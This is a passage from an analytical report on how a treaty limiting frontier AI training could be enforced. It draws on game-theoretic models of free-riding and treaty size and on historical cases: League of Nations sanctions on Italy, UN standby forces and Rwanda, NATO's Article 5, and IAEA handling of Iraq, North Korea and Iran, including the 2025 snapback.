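When an agreement has more than two parties, they may also disagree about which of them should punish a breach, or each may leave it to the others. Suppose one member of the imagined twelve-state treaty breaks it. Each of the other eleven would gain 3 points if the breach ended, and any of them could end it by imposing an embargo, but would lose 5 points by doing so. The eleven would gain 33 points in total for a loss of 5, but no state would act alone because it would lose more than it gained. If the state imposing the embargo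 lost only 2 points, each would act if it were sure that no other state would, but each would have a reason to wait for another to do it.

An agreement to limit AI faces two free-rider problems. Each state would like the others to limit their AI while it does not, and each would like the others to punish violators. A duty to punish does not solve the second problem, because somebody must then punish the states that neglect the duty.

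This problem would be severe for an AI embargo, because the costs would fall on the few countries whose companies make advanced chips and chip-making machines. If the eleven states shared the 5-point cost equally, each would pay less than half a point for a benefit of 3. They would still be tempted to withhold their shares after a breach, so a compensation fund would be more reliable if they paid into it beforehand. Two-party agreements avoid the second free-rider problem, but the injured state must bear the burden alone.

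### How many states an agreement can hold

No world government can make a state join a treaty or keep to it, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying in than by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that, under this condition, treaties on shared resources can achieve little when many countries are involved.

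Suppose each of twelve states can adopt a safety measure that gives all twelve 1 point each and takes 2.5 points from the state that adopts it. These payoffs are based on Barrett's 1998 paper. If all the states adopt the measure, each gets 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 points, and together they get 114.

- In a treaty of three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the remaining two would each lose half a point by carrying on, so they stop. The state that left ends up with nothing, and would have done better to stay.
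- In a treaty of four, each gets 1.5. If one leaves, the remaining three still gain by carrying on, so they do. The state that left now gets 3 points without paying, and is glad it went.

The treaty therefore settles at three members and produces 28.5 points, a quarter of what was possible. The larger treaty fails because the remaining members would hurt themselves by abandoning it, so their threat to do so is not believable.

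If the measure cost 11.5 points instead, all twelve states would have to adopt it for anyone to benefit, and any departure would end the treaty. All twelve would stay, but each would gain only half a point. Barrett finds that, in general, many countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

Real treaties are larger than this theory predicts. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have 25 members on average and more than three quarters have over five. Some may be large because they require little of their members. Others give states a reason to join that the simple model omits, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members.

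The result is less discouraging for a limit on frontier training. Only a few states could breach such a limit now, so a small treaty would cover most of the danger. That advantage would disappear if many more countries acquired the necessary chips. The model also treats all countries as equal and leaves out rivalry, although a state outside an AI treaty might gain a lead over its members as well as benefit from their restraint.

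Barrett (1998) argues that a treaty able to deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that compliance can be harder to secure than membership. A country decides on membership once and in public, but it chooses every day whether to comply, and the other members keep their promises until they discover the cheating. Harstad's view fits AI better, since a state can hide a training run much more easily than its absence from a treaty.

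### Why a long future makes terms harder to agree

In the two-state game, leaders who care more about the future are easier to deter. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the same patience can delay the agreement itself. In his model, two states first choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Once one concedes, they enter the enforcement phase, a prisoner's dilemma with a grim trigger and a delay before detection.

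The more the states value the future, the more the better deal is worth to them, because its advantages last. They also lose less by waiting, since a deal next year is worth nearly as much as a deal today. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states take an average of one year to agree. The same formula gives two years if they discount by 5 per cent, and five years if they discount by 2 per cent.

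The United States and China would each have reason to hold out for better terms. A limit set at today's largest training run would preserve the American lead, while a higher one would let China catch up before it applied. Strong penalties in the text would make the choice of terms matter more, because they would be harder to escape later. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they expect to cooperate for a shorter time, so an agreement with an early review date might be quicker to conclude. It would also deter cheating less, because a cheater would have less future cooperation to lose.

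Agreements with unequal terms are harder to enforce because the state with the worse deal is more tempted to break them. The same happens in Gan's model, where the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the leader would win half of strategic control in an open race, but only until month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 per cent, because the follower then gains less from keeping it.

Fearon's model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can agree on something in between. It is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience would still cause delay when they can compromise.

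States that expect any deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon predicts that they will instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate. The AI declarations of 2026 fit the first two predictions, but governments that had not decided what they wanted might have produced much the same texts.

### What a written penalty adds

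Writing a penalty into the text helps most by shaping what each state expects the other to do. Open racing remains an equilibrium in the two-state game and in Gan's model, so two states that would both prefer restraint may race because each expects the other to. Harstad suggests that international talks can be understood as a way for the parties to settle on a good equilibrium. If the agreement says publicly how breaches will be punished, each government has a reason to think that the other expects punishment and will therefore comply.

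Each side's expectations about the other matter even when both want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper, models rival firms that would each rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. Faster detection can even make matters worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A treaty that sets a common stopping date and a penalty for missing it would remove much of the reason to wait.

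The text can also define which events trigger the response. Inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest state, for instance because they miscount its chips. If false alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds and each one starts a permanent race, the agreement is worth less to both states, and the chance of detection needed to keep the agreement stable in the two-state game rises from 25 to 35 per cent. Negotiators can limit this damage by requiring a second inspection before any penalty, or by reserving the harshest response for undeclared sites. They have to balance these safeguards against the short time available to stop a real breach.

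Finally, the text can make a state worse off if it backs out of its promise to punish. In the twelve-state example, a state gives up 5 points to impose the embargo and gains 3, so acting alone leaves it 2 points worse off. It would still act if it stood to lose more than 2 by not acting, through a lost deposit or a damaged reputation. Governments do sometimes bind themselves in this way. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain why countries tempted to free-ride still accept clauses that bring a treaty into force only if enough of them join. Under such a clause, a hesitating state cannot stay out and count on the others to carry on without it.

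An agreement's wording cannot make governments willing to punish a violation if doing so would leave them worse off on balance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to be effective may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments have often declined to use penalties they had agreed to, and a potential violator can study that record. If it expects a 4-point sanction to be imposed only a quarter of the time, the sanction deters it no more than a certain loss of 1 point would.

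## Why do states avoid pledging troops and money in advance?

Since 1919, governments have made three large attempts to arrange sanctions or troops against an aggressor before they knew who it would be. They tried in the League of Nations, in the United Nations Charter of 1945, and in a UN roster of standby forces in the early 1990s. Each time they promised help in general terms but kept control over whether to send it, when, and how much.

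### How League members loosened a firm pledge

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, contained the boldest promise of the three. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its duty to settle disputes peacefully was automatically treated as having attacked all the others, which had agreed to cut off its trade and finance immediately. The military commitment was weaker because the League's Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

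The United States stayed out of the League of Nations because the Senate rejected its Covenant, largely over Article 10, in which members promised to preserve each other's territory against aggression. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge wanted a reservation letting Congress decide each case, and President Woodrow Wilson would not accept it.

The members that did join soon reinterpreted Article 16. On 4 October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions as provisional guidance. *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 New Zealand newspaper article on Papers Past, gives their full text. The resolutions let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan when the time came, because it was "not possible to decide beforehand, and in detail" what measures to take. A member that found a breach still had to act, which gave reluctant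 governments a good reason not to find one.

According to *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the time of the 1925 Locarno treaties, Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia argued that only the Council should rule on breaches and order penalties. The Dutch and British delegates wanted each state to keep its freedom of judgement, and their view prevailed.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Eight days later the League found Italy in breach by fifty votes to one, with three abstentions, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. From 18 November its members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, imports from Italy, and exports of certain war materials. Nearly all of them complied, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. But the banned exports did not include oil, coal, iron or steel, although Article 16,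 read literally, required members to stop all trade at once. In November the League postponed a decision on adding these materials, and in January it dropped the idea. When Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an oil embargo again in March 1936, opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it.

*Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) attributes the omission of oil from the League's sanctions to fear that Italy would attack League members, France's wish to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, and the absence of the United States, which produced two thirds of the world's oil. The pledge meant to make sanctions overwhelming had helped keep the United States out of the League. American neutrality law gave President Franklin Roosevelt no power to stop oil sales to Italy, and American shipments rose fivefold.

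Historians disagree about whether an oil embargo would have worked. Ristuccia's working paper concluded that an embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), found that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered oil residuals. The League's experts estimated that even a universal embargo would take three months or more to take full effect. An embargo agreed in November could have hurt Italy by the end of February. Eden's embargo would have taken full effect in June, a month after Italian troops entered Addis Ababa.

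The sanctions that members did impose were not trivial. In July 1936, a New Zealand newspaper (archived in Papers Past) reported an estimate that Italy had lost half its gold reserve. Strang thinks the boycott of Italian goods would have needed about a year to force Italy to abandon its campaign, but the League lifted the sanctions after eight months because Italy had already won.

### Why the Security Council never got its troops

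Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members pledged to provide troops, but only through agreements they would negotiate after signing. In February 1946 the Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out the details.

The committee reported in April 1947, and the United Nations' *Article 43*, a record of the Charter's use, contains the rival drafts. Four of the permanent members wanted each of the five to make a "comparable" contribution, whose mix of land, sea and air forces could differ widely. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both strength and composition. Under that rule, unless the Council made an exception, no permanent member could supply more aircraft or warships than the weakest of the five could match. The two sides were also planning for different wars, with American planners suggesting a total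 of twenty divisions and Soviet planners twelve.

They also disagreed about when the forces should go home. The Soviet draft required them to return to their own territory within 30 to 90 days of finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise. The others wanted withdrawal "as soon as possible", with the Council setting the dates. Moscow had few allies in the UN in 1947 and could reasonably worry about Western troops staying on.

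The Council failed to agree on the size of contributions and adjourned the debate on 15 July 1947 without discussing the other disputed articles. It never took the matter up again and removed it from its list in 1997. The Council has still authorised force, notably over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, by inviting willing states to supply the forces.

In *United Nations Peace Operations and Prospects for a Standby Force*, Scheffer (1995) recounts how President Bill Clinton's officials reconsidered Article 43 in the early 1990s, when the Cold War was no longer an obstacle. They decided against an agreement, preferring "to get peacekeeping right first". Scheffer, who was then an adviser to the American ambassador to the UN, adds that American commanders, like those of other countries, tended to resist arrangements that might put their troops under UN command.

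### Nineteen promises and Rwanda

As a substitute, the UN kept a roster of troops, police and equipment that governments might lend for peacekeeping. These stayed in their home countries until the UN asked for them. Every offer was conditional, so a government on the roster could still refuse.

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began a genocide against the Tutsi minority. They murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, after which Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270. On 17 May the Council authorised 5,500 troops. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, reported in his *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace* in January 1995 that none of the nineteen governments with forces on standby at the time had agreed to contribute.

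Some African governments offered infantry but lacked vehicles, and the UN spent weeks negotiating the lease of American armoured carriers. On 25 July, after the genocide had ended with perhaps 800,000 people dead, the mission had about 550 soldiers. Laegreid writes that the roster gave UN staff a clearer overview of the troops potentially available but could not guarantee that governments would send them.

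France, by contrast, moved quickly because it wanted to intervene. On 22 June the Council authorised a separate French-led operation, and French troops entered Rwanda the next day. France had been close to the Hutu government, and critics accused it of letting killers escape. Scheffer gives a more benign example of a quick deployment from 1973, when a UN emergency force put 600 men into the Middle East within 48 hours, although the UN had no permanent force.

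More governments joined the roster after Rwanda, but there was little sign that they were making firmer commitments. By June 1995 it had 44 participants. Thirty had listed specific capabilities, ten had supplied the technical data that planners needed to move them, and only Jordan and Denmark had signed a memorandum setting out the legal details. The United States listed capabilities such as airlift and medical support but stated that the list implied no prior commitment.

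Boutros-Ghali proposed going further by having battalions from several countries train together and stay at high readiness. He admitted that their value would depend on whether the Security Council could count on getting them in an emergency. Denmark and several other states set up a standby brigade in 1996, but each member decided case by case whether to take part. The brigade deployed only a few times before its members closed it in 2009.

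### Firm wording that leaves room to refuse

Governments sometimes want an adversary to believe a promise they are unwilling to make unconditionally. Two well-known texts achieve this in different ways.

Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949, treats an armed attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. Each ally must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so an ally could meet this duty by sending medical supplies. The Brussels Treaty of 1948 was stricter. Its five West European members promised each other all the military and other aid in their power. American senators would not accept such wording, and Article 11 of the NATO treaty adds that members will carry out its provisions under their own constitutional processes.

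The allies must also agree that an armed attack has taken place. They have invoked Article 5 only once, after the 11 September 2001 attacks on the United States. The Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained* (2026) notes that they declared the next day that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, but did not confirm this until 2 October. It warns that an aggressor could use such a delay to achieve limited objectives.

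The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994 promises much less than its reputation suggests. Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and in return Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect its borders and refrain from force against it. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) promises outside help only in its fourth paragraph, which commits the three powers to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". In any other dispute about the commitments, the parties would consult.

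The English title of the Budapest Memorandum refers to "assurances", which American negotiators chose because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. But the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean guarantees, and all three versions are equally valid. Three days after signing, the British government told Parliament that its assurances concerned seeking Security Council action and limits on its own use of nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1994).

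When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, and the Russian foreign minister declined to attend. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its full-scale invasion. The United States and its allies have since given Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, none of which the memorandum required.

| Text | What a state must do | What the state can still decide |
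|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 16, as members read it from 1921 | Join economic pressure if it finds a breach | Whether there has been a breach |
| UN Charter, Article 43 | Negotiate an agreement to supply forces | The size and terms of its contribution, including whether to ratify the agreement |
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | Assist an ally under armed attack | Whether to recognise the attack, and what help to give |
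| Budapest Memorandum | Respect Ukraine's borders, consult, and go to the Security Council in nuclear cases | Everything else, including any military help |

How much a promise deters depends on more than its wording. NATO's commitment is loosely worded, yet for most of the alliance's history few governments have doubted that a Soviet or Russian attack would meet armed resistance, because allied troops were stationed in its path. Ukraine had no such troops on its territory.

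### What governments were protecting

States keep control over decisions about war partly because domestic law requires it. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so no treaty can guarantee American army funding for a decade. In 1945 Congress agreed to let the president use a fixed number of soldiers under an Article 43 agreement with the UN without further approval, provided Congress had first approved the agreement. Using a larger force would require a new vote. In 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, generally in advance.

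Domestic law does not fully explain this reluctance. Harry Truman sent American forces to Korea without a vote in Congress. The Soviet Union helped block Article 43 even though it had no independent legislature to satisfy.

Smaller countries have worried more about being dragged into other countries' wars. In 1921 the Scandinavian governments asked for a rule allowing the League's Council to excuse a member from a blockade that would put it in serious danger. Sweden explained that a great power might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its economic interests there. Strang finds that Britain's leaders also wanted above all to avoid war with Italy in 1935, and regarded sanctions as a necessary evil forced on them by public opinion before an election. A country hosting inspectors or sabotage teams for an AI treaty could similarly become a target, especially if it bordered the violator.

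Free-riding is harder to prove, because no government gives it as a reason. The best evidence is military spending in NATO. When the allies reaffirmed a guideline of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence in 2014, only three of them were meeting it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser had already argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that the largest members tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. The European Union's battlegroups, rapid-response units of about 1,500 soldiers, had the same problem. From 2007 two were usually on call, but the countries whose turn it was would have paid most of the cost of any mission, and no government sent one into action in the next eighteen years.

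Free-riding alone does not explain Rwanda, though. Each of the nineteen governments may have hoped that another would go, but the killing of the Belgians had also shown how dangerous the mission was, and few outside powers thought they had much at stake.

States cannot estimate the cost of responding to an unknown breach. The League of Nations' members made this point in 1921, and the UN's experience after the Cold War gave governments further reason for caution. The annual cost of peacekeeping rose from about $0.5 billion in 1991 to more than $3 billion in 1994. Congress responded by capping the American share at 25 per cent, below what the UN charged. It later raised the cap for limited periods, but since the 2017 financial year the shortfall has again added to American arrears. The cost of an advance pledge to respond to a forbidden AI training run would be even harder to estimate, because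 the response might take a few months of export controls, or a war if the violator had dispersed its chips in hardened sites.

Governments also fear that the enforcers might be turned against the states that founded them. The Soviet Union's demands in 1947 make most sense as a response to this fear, which later events partly justified. In November 1950, the Soviet Union could veto action in the UN Security Council, but the West had a majority in the General Assembly. The Assembly recommended that members keep units ready to serve on the recommendation of either body, which would have given the Soviet Union's rivals a way around its veto.

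The same fear would be acute for AI, because the states whose support an enforcement body most needed would also be the most likely to be accused of violations. The United States, which has most of the frontier data centres and already rejects central control of AI, would be paying for a force that might first be used against a data centre on its own territory.

### What international inspectors and AI institutes live on

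States do pay for international bodies in advance through annual dues, but the dues are modest and states often pay them late. The figures below are approximate where the budget changes each year.

| Body | Funding | Arrears or limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion for 2026 | A record $1.57 billion unpaid at the end of 2025 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About €430 million a year, over a third of it for nuclear safeguards | Members lose their vote once they owe two years' dues |
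| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About €80 million a year | The same two-year rule |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Depends on one government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in the 2024 budget | Depends on one government |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Depends on one government |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Support from existing UN resources | Forty experts serving in a personal capacity, with no inspection powers |

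The UN's unpaid dues at the end of 2025 equalled about two fifths of that year's regular budget, and in January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned that the organisation faced financial collapse. The UN had already said in October 2025 that it would have to withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers because it could not pay for them. If an AI treaty relied on dues to fund data centre inspections, a large member could weaken them by paying late, without breaking any rule about AI.

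The IAEA has had a milder version of this problem. The United States covers about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and usually pays late in the year because of its own budget calendar. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members also held the budget almost flat in real terms, even as inspectors took on more work. They were more willing to pay for specific work on problems that worried them. When the agency began monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, at an estimated €9.2 million a year, it relied at first on voluntary contributions.

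Britain's AI institute has roughly as much money as the whole chemical weapons inspectorate, but it evaluates models, largely with developers' cooperation, and has no authority over other countries. None of the AI bodies in the table could establish that a treaty breach had occurred abroad or pay for a response to one.

Given these sums, expense seems a poor explanation for the lack of an AI inspectorate. A single frontier data centre costs billions of dollars, several times what the IAEA spends in a year. Governments also commit far larger sums to institutions when they keep control of how the money is used. Members of the International Monetary Fund have committed more than $600 billion in quotas, which largely determine their votes and give the United States a veto over the most important decisions. However, the IMF lends this money and expects it back, while an enforcement fund would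 spend it, perhaps against one of the contributors.

### Why NATO's members did commit forces

NATO is the obvious counterexample. For decades, its members have kept troops, headquarters and war plans in place in case of attack, under a permanent command structure that an American general has always led.

The North Atlantic Treaty, signed in April 1949, pledged no troops. Under Article 3, members promised to develop their capacity to resist attack, and Article 9 created a council and a defence committee to work out how. The allies agreed on an integrated force only in December 1950, six months after North Korea invaded the South and made a Soviet attack on Western Europe look plausible. Even then, the US Senate debated for months before approving four more divisions for Europe in April 1951, and it asked that no others be sent without the consent of Congress.

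A shared threat was necessary, but several other things made the commitment possible:

- The adversary was outside the alliance, so no member expected the force to be used against itself.
- The troops were stationed where the fighting would begin. An attack on West Germany would have killed American, British and French soldiers on the first day, which made it hard for their governments to stay out.
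- The United States was rich enough to carry much of the cost and wanted the command.
- Governments kept ultimate authority over their own soldiers, and handed NATO commanders only defined powers for defined tasks. France left the integrated command in 1966 and remained a member of the alliance.

NATO members have pooled very little money. The alliance's common budgets came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, roughly 0.3 per cent of what members spent on defence, and national governments controlled the rest. Members' spending has risen with the threat. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and under heavy American pressure, more allies met the guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and NATO expected all of them to reach it in 2025.

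Governments considering a treaty to limit AI training might also face a shared threat, if they came to fear superintelligence as much as Western Europe feared the Soviet army. Some of NATO's conditions would then apply. States could station inspectors from several countries at each large data centre, so that expelling them would harm many governments at once. A few rich members could bear most of the cost, each paying only for forces under its own command.

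NATO's members arm themselves against outsiders, but an AI treaty would have to deter its own parties, and NATO has no procedure for that. In January 2026 the Trump administration threatened to seize Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a fellow NATO member. Invoking Article 5 requires unanimity, as the Belfer Center's explainer points out, so the United States could have blocked a collective response if it had attacked.

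## What happened when arms control treaties were broken?

Unlike NATO, arms control treaties have to restrain their own members. The best record comes from the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose negotiators settled very different amounts before signature. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies on an existing agency for inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created its own inspectorate, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate.

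The table sets out six breaches. The delays run from the exposure of the breach or, for Syria, from the attacks themselves.

| Breach | Fixed beforehand | Who exposed it | Who ruled on it | First international penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Inspections, referral to the Security Council | Inspectors sent in after the 1991 Gulf War | IAEA board | Sanctions and forced disarmament | None; both preceded the ruling |
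| North Korea, nuclear | The same | IAEA inspectors, 1992–93 | IAEA board | UN sanctions, October 2006 | Over 13 years |
| Iran, nuclear | The same | An exiled opposition group, August 2002 | IAEA board | UN sanctions, December 2006 | Over 4 years |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Automatic return of UN sanctions | IAEA inspectors, July 2019 | France, Germany and Britain | UN sanctions, September 2025 | Over 6 years |
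| Syria, chemical | An inspectorate and a list of penalties | OPCW investigators | OPCW members | Loss of votes, April 2021 | 4 years |
| Soviet Union, biological | Complaint to the Security Council | Defectors, 1989–92 | Nobody | None | – |

### The agency behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The treaty lists no penalties, so the procedure for handling violations comes from the IAEA's older statute.

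Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to a board of member governments, now 35. The board must tell the state to correct the violation and report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for equipment back. The agency's members may also suspend the state by a two-thirds vote. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat find in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* that safeguards have practically no other formal sanctions behind them. A state that receives little help from the agency does not have much to lose from these measures.

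Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the IAEA's board may report a state if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board doesn't need proof of diversion or of a bomb, so a government that refuses access can put itself in breach. But the agency's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and the board decides each case by vote or consensus.

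By 2022 the IAEA board had reported six states to the UN Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. New leaders in Romania disclosed an experiment from the Ceaușescu years, and Libya confessed to a weapons programme that it had agreed to abandon. The Council punished neither, which suggests that the procedure can reward honesty. The board did not report South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. The board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, concludes that no case had followed the straightforward path set out in the statute, and that every case had caused political controversy.

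### Iraq, where the penalties came first

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile enriching uranium in secret, partly at a research centre they visited. The inspectors missed this because they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared.

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed its nuclear weapons programme. On 3 April 1991, five weeks after the fighting stopped, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and its longer-range missiles, and the trade embargo imposed in August 1990 would stay until it did. The Council put the IAEA in charge of nuclear disarmament and created a special commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. Both had much wider rights of access than under the NPT. In June, Iraqi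 soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away. The IAEA board found Iraq in non-compliance three weeks later.

The inspectors removed the last known weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq by early 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, UNSCOM made considerable progress with the other weapons but could not verify Iraq's claim to have destroyed them all. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years.

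Iraq's claim turned out to be mostly true. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. Charles Duelfer, who directed the search, told the US Senate that the nuclear programme had also ended after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. PBS (2004) reports that Duelfer thought Saddam Hussein had mainly wanted to end the sanctions and meant to resume weapons work once they were gone.

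Iraq is the strongest evidence that outsiders can disarm a determined violator. However, none of the measures that disarmed Iraq were in the NPT. The UN Security Council designed them after the violations, for a country that had just lost a war and that no permanent member was willing to protect.

Iraq also had reason to doubt that complying would end the sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the idea that the Security Council should lift them once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. An AI treaty that set its penalties in advance could avoid this problem by also specifying what a violator must do to have them lifted.

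### North Korea and the thirteen-year gap

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, only once and that the amount was about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two more sites, which American satellite photographs suggested were stores of nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

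The IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993, less than a year after the first inspection. But the Council only called on the country to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because China opposed sanctions. In June 1994 the board used one of the few penalties it could impose itself and cut off technical aid to North Korea, except for medical projects. North Korea left the agency three days later.

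A bargain stopped North Korea's plutonium production for the next eight years. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. It gave one day's notice, arguing that it had used up the rest of the required three months in 1993.

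The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council agreed on sanctions within five days and has tightened them many times since, but North Korea has carried out five more tests. The breach was decisive because later penalties could make North Korea poorer but could not undo it.

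### How the Iran deal kept the veto out

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. Iran did not comply with most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). It did enter negotiations after further American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half.

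Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It was a political commitment that nobody signed or ratified as a treaty. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it and accept closer inspection. In return, the others agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Six days after the deal, the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which gave parts of it legal force.

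The negotiators expected that Russia or China might one day veto new sanctions, and that the United States, Britain or France would not give up sanctions without a way to restore them. Their answer, called snapback, had these steps:

1. A participant that suspected a breach could take it to a joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it.
2. Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, or both at once, had another 15 days. The commission then had five days to consider the board's opinion.
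3. If still dissatisfied, the complaining state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
4. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
5. Unless the Council adopted that resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions came back.

The fourth and fifth steps reverse the usual effect of a veto. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* explains that the state that complained could veto continued sanctions relief, and no state could veto the return of sanctions. The whole process took at most about 65 days. Snapback was settled in advance more fully than any other enforcement procedure in this record, because negotiators had already agreed on who could complain, the penalty and the deadline.

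The Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring sanctions had two weaknesses. First, Iran stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so using the penalty would probably end the agreement. That left no suitable response to small breaches. Second, the procedure put only Iran at risk. When Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while Iran was complying, Iran's only remedy under the deal was to stop complying too.

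Iran began to exceed the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019. In January 2020 the three European participants took the first step toward snapback but went no further because they still hoped to save the deal. The United States tried to trigger snapback later that year, but the UN Security Council's president ruled that a state that had left the deal could not use it.

### Snapback in 2025

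Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 and its snapback clause expired. They acted then largely because of the expiry date. Just Security's account suggests that if they had waited any longer, they would have lost their only means of imposing UN penalties that Russia and China could not block. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, restored inspections and accounted for its enriched uranium.

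On 19 September, four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 28 September, a month after the notification and more than six years after the first breach. Almost all of the delay came from governments deciding whether to start the procedure.

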